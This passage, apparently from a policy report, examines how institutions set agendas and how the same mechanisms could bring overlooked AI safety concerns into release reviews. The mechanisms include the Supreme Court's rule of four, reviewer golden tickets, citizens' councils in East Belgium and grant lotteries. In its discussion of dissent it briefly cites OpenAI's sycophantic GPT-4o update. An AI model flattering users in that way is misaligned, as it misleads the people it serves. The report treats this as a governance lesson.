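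Restricting who may file reduces the workload further. This is largely why British regulators can promise a reasoned answer in 90 days, since few organisations qualify and each has a reputation to protect. The restriction disadvantages people whose concern no qualifying organisation will take up. Consumer groups look for harms that affect many people, so they could reasonably pass over a fault that only one hospital group had noticed. Which? itself argued for letting a wide range of organisations complain about online safety, because users could otherwise complain only to the companies.

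More staff would avoid both problems but cost more money. The Ombudsman's 2025 budget was about €15.6 million, or roughly €32,000 for each inquiry opened. This is a crude measure because it includes the cost of everything else the office does, but at that rate another 100 inquiries a year would cost about €3 million. The office would also have to find investigators who could work in the EU's languages, and a safety body would have to compete with AI companies for people who understand agent memory.

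Staff can save some time by grouping reports about the same flaw, investigating it once and sending everyone the same answer. FLARE-AI's standard format should make this easier. It could also add to their workload, because a report sent to twelve organisations may need twelve people to read it. Unless the recipients agree who will investigate, their combined extra work could exceed the day of typing that the form saves the engineer.

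AI could help sort concerns. The European Ombudsman is testing a system that summarises long documents and improves drafts, but the office doesn't use it to decide whether complaints are admissible or which to handle first. The same limits are sensible for a safety body, at least until someone has tested such a system on reports that later proved correct. A model trained on past decisions could learn to reject, much faster than staff did, the same unfamiliar concerns they used to reject.

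## Changing who chooses the agenda

A better channel for reports doesn't change who decides which reports go further. The hospital engineer from the invented case could file a perfect report through FLARE-AI, and it would still reach the same safety team with the same list of dangerous capabilities. Some institutions have changed who decides, for example by letting a minority of members force a hearing or by choosing citizens by lot.

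### Four votes out of nine

People file about 7,000 petitions a year with the US Supreme Court, which can refuse almost any of them. The Court hears a case if four of its nine justices vote to hear it, although deciding the case takes a majority. This rule is a minority trigger, meaning that it lets fewer than half of a body's members put an item on its agenda.

The Federal Judicial Center's *The Supreme Court's Rule of Four* traces the rule to an informal practice that justices described to Congress before it passed a 1925 law letting the Court choose most of its cases. Some politicians feared that the Court would use this freedom to avoid difficult issues, and the rule helped reassure them. One justice testified that three votes were sometimes enough. Four later became a firm minimum, and in the 1970s Justice John Paul Stevens failed to persuade his colleagues to raise it to five.

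Lowering the number of votes needed to hear a concern makes a large difference if members judge independently. Suppose a body of nine receives 1,000 concerns, of which 20 are well founded. Each member has a 30% chance of finding a well-founded concern worth hearing, and a 10% chance of finding a weak one worth hearing.

| Votes needed | Chance of a hearing if well founded | Chance of a hearing if weak | Well-founded concerns heard | Weak concerns heard |
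|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 10% | 0.1% | 2 | 1 |
| Four | 27% | 0.8% | 5 | 8 |
| Three | 54% | 5% | 11 | 52 |

Lowering the threshold from five votes to four adds about three well-founded concerns and seven weak ones. Lowering it again to three adds another five well-founded concerns, but also 44 weak ones.

Members of a real committee often have similar training and read the same summaries, so their judgements are correlated. If they always agreed, a well-founded concern would get nine votes 30% of the time and none otherwise, and the threshold wouldn't matter. Less extremely, suppose half of the well-founded concerns are familiar, with a 55% chance of each member's vote, and half are unfamiliar, with a 5% chance, so the average is still 30%. Lowering the threshold from five to three now raises recall only from 31% to 48%, and nearly all of the gain comes from familiar concerns. An unfamiliar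 one has less than a 1% chance of getting even three votes. A minority trigger can make up for noise in members' judgements, but it does little about a prejudice they share, such as reviewers' penalty for novelty.

The Supreme Court doesn't publish its votes on which cases to hear, but three retired justices left records of them. Cordray and Cordray's *Strategy in Supreme Court Case Selection* uses these records to study 539 cases from five terms between 1984 and 1993. In 157 cases (29%), only four justices had voted for a hearing, so majority rule would have kept those cases out.

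The Court decided 38% of those 157 cases unanimously, not far below the 43% for all its cases. Many justices who had voted against a hearing therefore agreed about the outcome with the colleagues who had wanted one. They had probably voted against it because they thought the case unimportant, rather than because they feared the result. Pairs of justices also agreed less often about which of the granted cases to hear (58%) than about how to decide cases (66%). This helps a minority trigger work, because it depends on members judging differently.

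Even when four justices vote to hear a case, the other five can dismiss it on the ground that the Court should never have taken it. In 1952 Justice William O. Douglas objected that such dismissals would undermine the rule of four.

Justices may also vote against hearing a case they care about because they expect to lose it. Cordray and Cordray cite an estimate that such "defensive denials" kept at least 18 cases off the docket in the 1982 term, though *A Rule of Four, Five, or Three* notes that strategic behaviour is hard to measure. The engineer's supporters on a standards committee might hold back her proposal for the same reason, if a formal rejection would make it harder to raise again. In an AI company where one executive decides on releases, a minority has no vote to trigger.

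### One reviewer's override

Some research funders have lowered the threshold to a single vote. Since 2017 Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has let each reviewer guarantee funding for one proposal, regardless of the other reviewers' opinions. The US National Science Foundation has proposed trials of the same idea, called a golden ticket. Its supporters believe that averaging scores works against proposals that one reviewer loves and the rest dislike.

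Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested this belief on 10,625 papers that the AI conference ICLR had rejected. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year, choosing those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, the extra papers would have attracted about as many citations as rejects picked at random. Extra papers chosen for having the next-best average scores would have ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations.

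The rule of four is closer to the method that did well. Lowering the threshold from five yes votes to four lets in the items with the next most support, whereas a member with a golden ticket can bypass all of those and choose an item that no other member likes.

Wang inferred enthusiasm from scores and didn't observe anyone using a real golden ticket. A reviewer with only one ticket might use it for reasons the scores don't show. The study also measured average citations, while golden tickets are meant to find rare breakthroughs. Averages are a problem for a safety body too, since one neglected disaster could matter more than the average quality of everything else it examined.

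### Citizens who pick their own topics

A citizens' assembly in Ireland influenced one of the country's most divisive decisions, but parliament chose its agenda. In 2016 parliament asked 99 randomly chosen citizens to consider abortion and four other subjects. They recommended a more liberal abortion law, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters backed removing the constitutional ban.

East Belgium, a German-speaking region of around 80,000 people, lets citizens choose the questions too. In 2019 its parliament set up a permanent citizens' council of 24 members, drawn by lot from former participants in citizens' assemblies. The council picks topics, and a new assembly of up to 50 randomly selected residents discusses each one. Parliament must then debate the recommendations at least twice (Chwalisz, 2019). The recommendations aren't binding, but politicians must either carry them out or formally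 justify not doing so (Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues, 2024, *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*).

*Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, an article by supporters of citizens' assemblies, reports that parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in whole or in modified form. Seven of the 14 recommendations on care had an effect. The region now gives nursing students scholarships, which they must repay if they go on to work elsewhere. The regional broadcaster BRF reported that care homes must have councils of residents and relatives. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) also cites a ban on smartphones in schools, which took effect in 2025 after one group of citizens proposed a partial ban and another proposed a total one.

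The government would probably have done some of this anyway. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Ostbelgien Model* that in the early years, citizens often recommended things that already existed to some degree or were too vague to turn into law. So staff encouraged citizens to explain their reasons, so that politicians could act on the idea even if they couldn't use the wording.

Parliament has also taken back part of the agenda. At least one topic must now come from its Bureau, where the political groups settle parliamentary business. This may make politicians more likely to use the results, but it also lets them fill the council's time with their own topics. The original plan allowed up to three assemblies a year, but the staff and the council couldn't follow up so many recommendations at once, and the law now provides for about one. Parliament did, however, make it easier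 for residents to propose topics by dropping a 100-signature requirement that few proposals had met.

The six topics so far have been care, inclusive education, housing, digital skills, immigrant integration, and pupils' skills. Residents can see problems with all of these in their daily lives. A similar council might well take up AI in hospitals, but the engineer would struggle to interest it in how an agent labels its own notes.

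### What AI companies ask the public

AI companies have also asked the public for input. In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. Meta worked with Stanford researchers to ask people in four countries how chatbots should behave. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people and used their answers to revise its published principles for model behaviour.

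Participants had some influence. In Anthropic's exercise, they could write rules that nobody at the company had thought of. But in each exercise the company had chosen the subject, which was mostly how a model should answer its users. None let the public add a danger to the list that a release review must consider, or decide whether to delay a release for longer testing.

Many people would apparently like a say in those questions. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. But a poll is a weak guide to what people would conclude after hearing the arguments, and here too the respondents didn't choose the question. A company that wanted to go further could copy East Belgium and let a randomly chosen panel add one item a year to the agenda of its release review. The company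 would still make the decision, but it would have to consider a subject it hadn't chosen.

### Drawing lots among proposals

Several research funders now draw lots for grants. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that most set a minimum standard and choose at random among the proposals that meet it. This fits Boudreau's conclusion that reviewers are better at removing poor work than at ranking good work. For example, Wang cites an analysis of 620 successful Australian applications, 59% of which would sometimes have failed with different reviewers.

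The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery for its small grants since 2022. The academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the scheme with two academy schemes without a lottery. They attribute about 500 extra applicants a year to the lottery, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers.

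Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that non-white researchers' share of applications rose from 25% to 35%, and their share of awards from 19% to 34%. If their chances relative to white applicants had stayed the same, the extra applications would have raised their share of awards only to about 27%, so those who applied seem to have fared better. The gap between applications and awards persisted for Asian applicants, who submitted 13% of applications and won 11% of awards before the lottery was introduced, and 19% and 17% afterwards. A lottery can't remove bias from the first stage, where the academy's fellows still decide who meets the standard.

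Nobody knows yet whether the lottery leads to better or worse research. The grants last up to two years, and the academy has extended the trial to 2028 partly to find out. The academy introduced the lottery to reduce the burden on assessors, but they now have nearly twice as many applications to check. One German funding line avoids that problem by drawing lots before peer review. A study listed in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) links this approach to lower estimated costs and more women among the researchers.

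A lottery can pick a clearly weaker proposal over a clearly stronger one. A funder can reduce this risk by accepting the best proposals outright and drawing lots only among borderline ones. Reviewers' scores still carry some information below the top proposals, since the runners-up in Wang's study ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than a random draw from the same rejected papers.

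A safety body could also give rejected concerns a second chance through a random draw, but few would be picked. The review panel in this report's first example had time for 50 of 200 concerns, and its screener found 15 of the 20 well-founded ones. If the panel filled five of its 50 places by a draw from the concerns the screener left out, it would lose up to 1.5 well-founded concerns a year and recover about 0.2. A concern that a manager had quietly suppressed would have about a 3% chance of being drawn.

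The draw would be more useful for measuring how much the screener misses, because the manager couldn't influence which concerns came up. Drawing five a year is too few, since that would turn up only about two well-founded concerns in a decade. Funders get a similar benefit from lotteries, which choose winners by chance alone. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, used a New Zealand funding lottery as a randomised trial and followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years.

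### Real and appointed dissenters

A committee worried about its blind spots can ask a member to play devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that this works as well as real disagreement, and describes two experiments on it in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first, each participant used a computer to discuss an injured person's compensation with three supposed colleagues, whose messages the experimenters had written. The participants all favoured a low sum. In some groups, one colleague argued for a high sum, either because she apparently believed in it or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were the same in both cases. Participants who faced the apparently sincere dissenter then considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate thought of more reasons for their original view.

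The second experiment used a management problem and counted the solutions participants came up with afterwards. Only a real dissenter led them to produce more. A devil's advocate had no such effect, even when everyone knew she believed what she was arguing.

An experiment with 135 groups of three gives an idea of how much real disagreement can help. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked each group to choose among four job candidates. For most groups, the researchers divided the information among members, who could identify the best candidate only by combining what they knew.

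| Members' views before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but all favoured wrong candidates | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and at least one favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement seems to have helped even when everybody was wrong, although the difference between 7% and 26% is barely statistically significant. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes instead of 15 and brought up more of the available information. One dissenter against two helped as much as a three-way split.

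Appointing someone to dissent still seems better than having no dissent. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a review which found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. But in an experiment with 201 employees and managers, *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option.

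The experimenters set the question for these short discussions, so the results show how dissent affects a decision rather than whether it brings new questions onto an agenda. They are most relevant to cases like OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, where some testers already felt that something was wrong. Bringing one of those testers into the release meeting would probably have helped more than asking an executive to argue against the release. A body whose members all agree has to find a real dissenter elsewhere, and whoever chooses the dissenter may prefer someone easy to get along with.

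### Reserved seats and paid participation

Some of the best evidence that reserved seats change an agenda comes from Indian village councils. A 1993 constitutional amendment reserved a third of council leaderships for women, and some states chose the reserved villages effectively at random. The economists Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo compared 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan and found that women leaders invested more in what women in their villages had asked for, particularly drinking water.

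Those women ran their councils, while the consumer and trade union organisations on Europe's AI standards committee don't have a vote, so the Indian results may have little relevance to them.

California's utilities regulator reimburses consumer groups for taking part in its proceedings, but only if it finds that they made a substantial contribution to the decision. This rewards useful evidence rather than attendance. But a group has to cover its own costs until the case is over, and the regulator judges whether its own critics were helpful, so a payment shows only that the regulator thought they were. If a standards body adopted the same rule, the hospital engineer could claim for her three-week test only after the committee had accepted her argument.

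### Should experts choose?

The head of a safety institute might object that experts should choose the agenda, because lay people and lotteries will miss technical risks. Some of the evidence supports this. East Belgium's council has kept to subjects that residents know from experience, and reviewers' average scores identified better papers than chance did. An institute that replaced its technical staff with randomly chosen citizens would probably lose most reports like the engineer's.

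But experts who think alike can all miss the same thing. In the experiment with job candidates, 93% of the groups that began in agreement chose wrongly, even though their members had all the necessary information between them. Adding more experts with the same training wouldn't help much. Experts may also have a stake in the answer, particularly if they work for the company whose product is under review, whereas a citizen chosen by lot is unlikely to have one.

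Knowing about a risk doesn't always get it onto an agenda. Researchers had listed harms to chatbot users years before OpenAI began routinely testing for emotional reliance.

The objection is also weaker against some designs than others. The rule of four leaves the choice with experts and changes only how many of them have to agree. And citizens can choose a question without understanding the technical answer. A citizens' council could ask whether AI agents in hospitals stay safe when they run for weeks, and let specialists design the test. The engineer would then get her three-week test even if nobody on the council had heard of agent memory. East Belgium hasn't yet tried this with a danger residents couldn't see for themselves.
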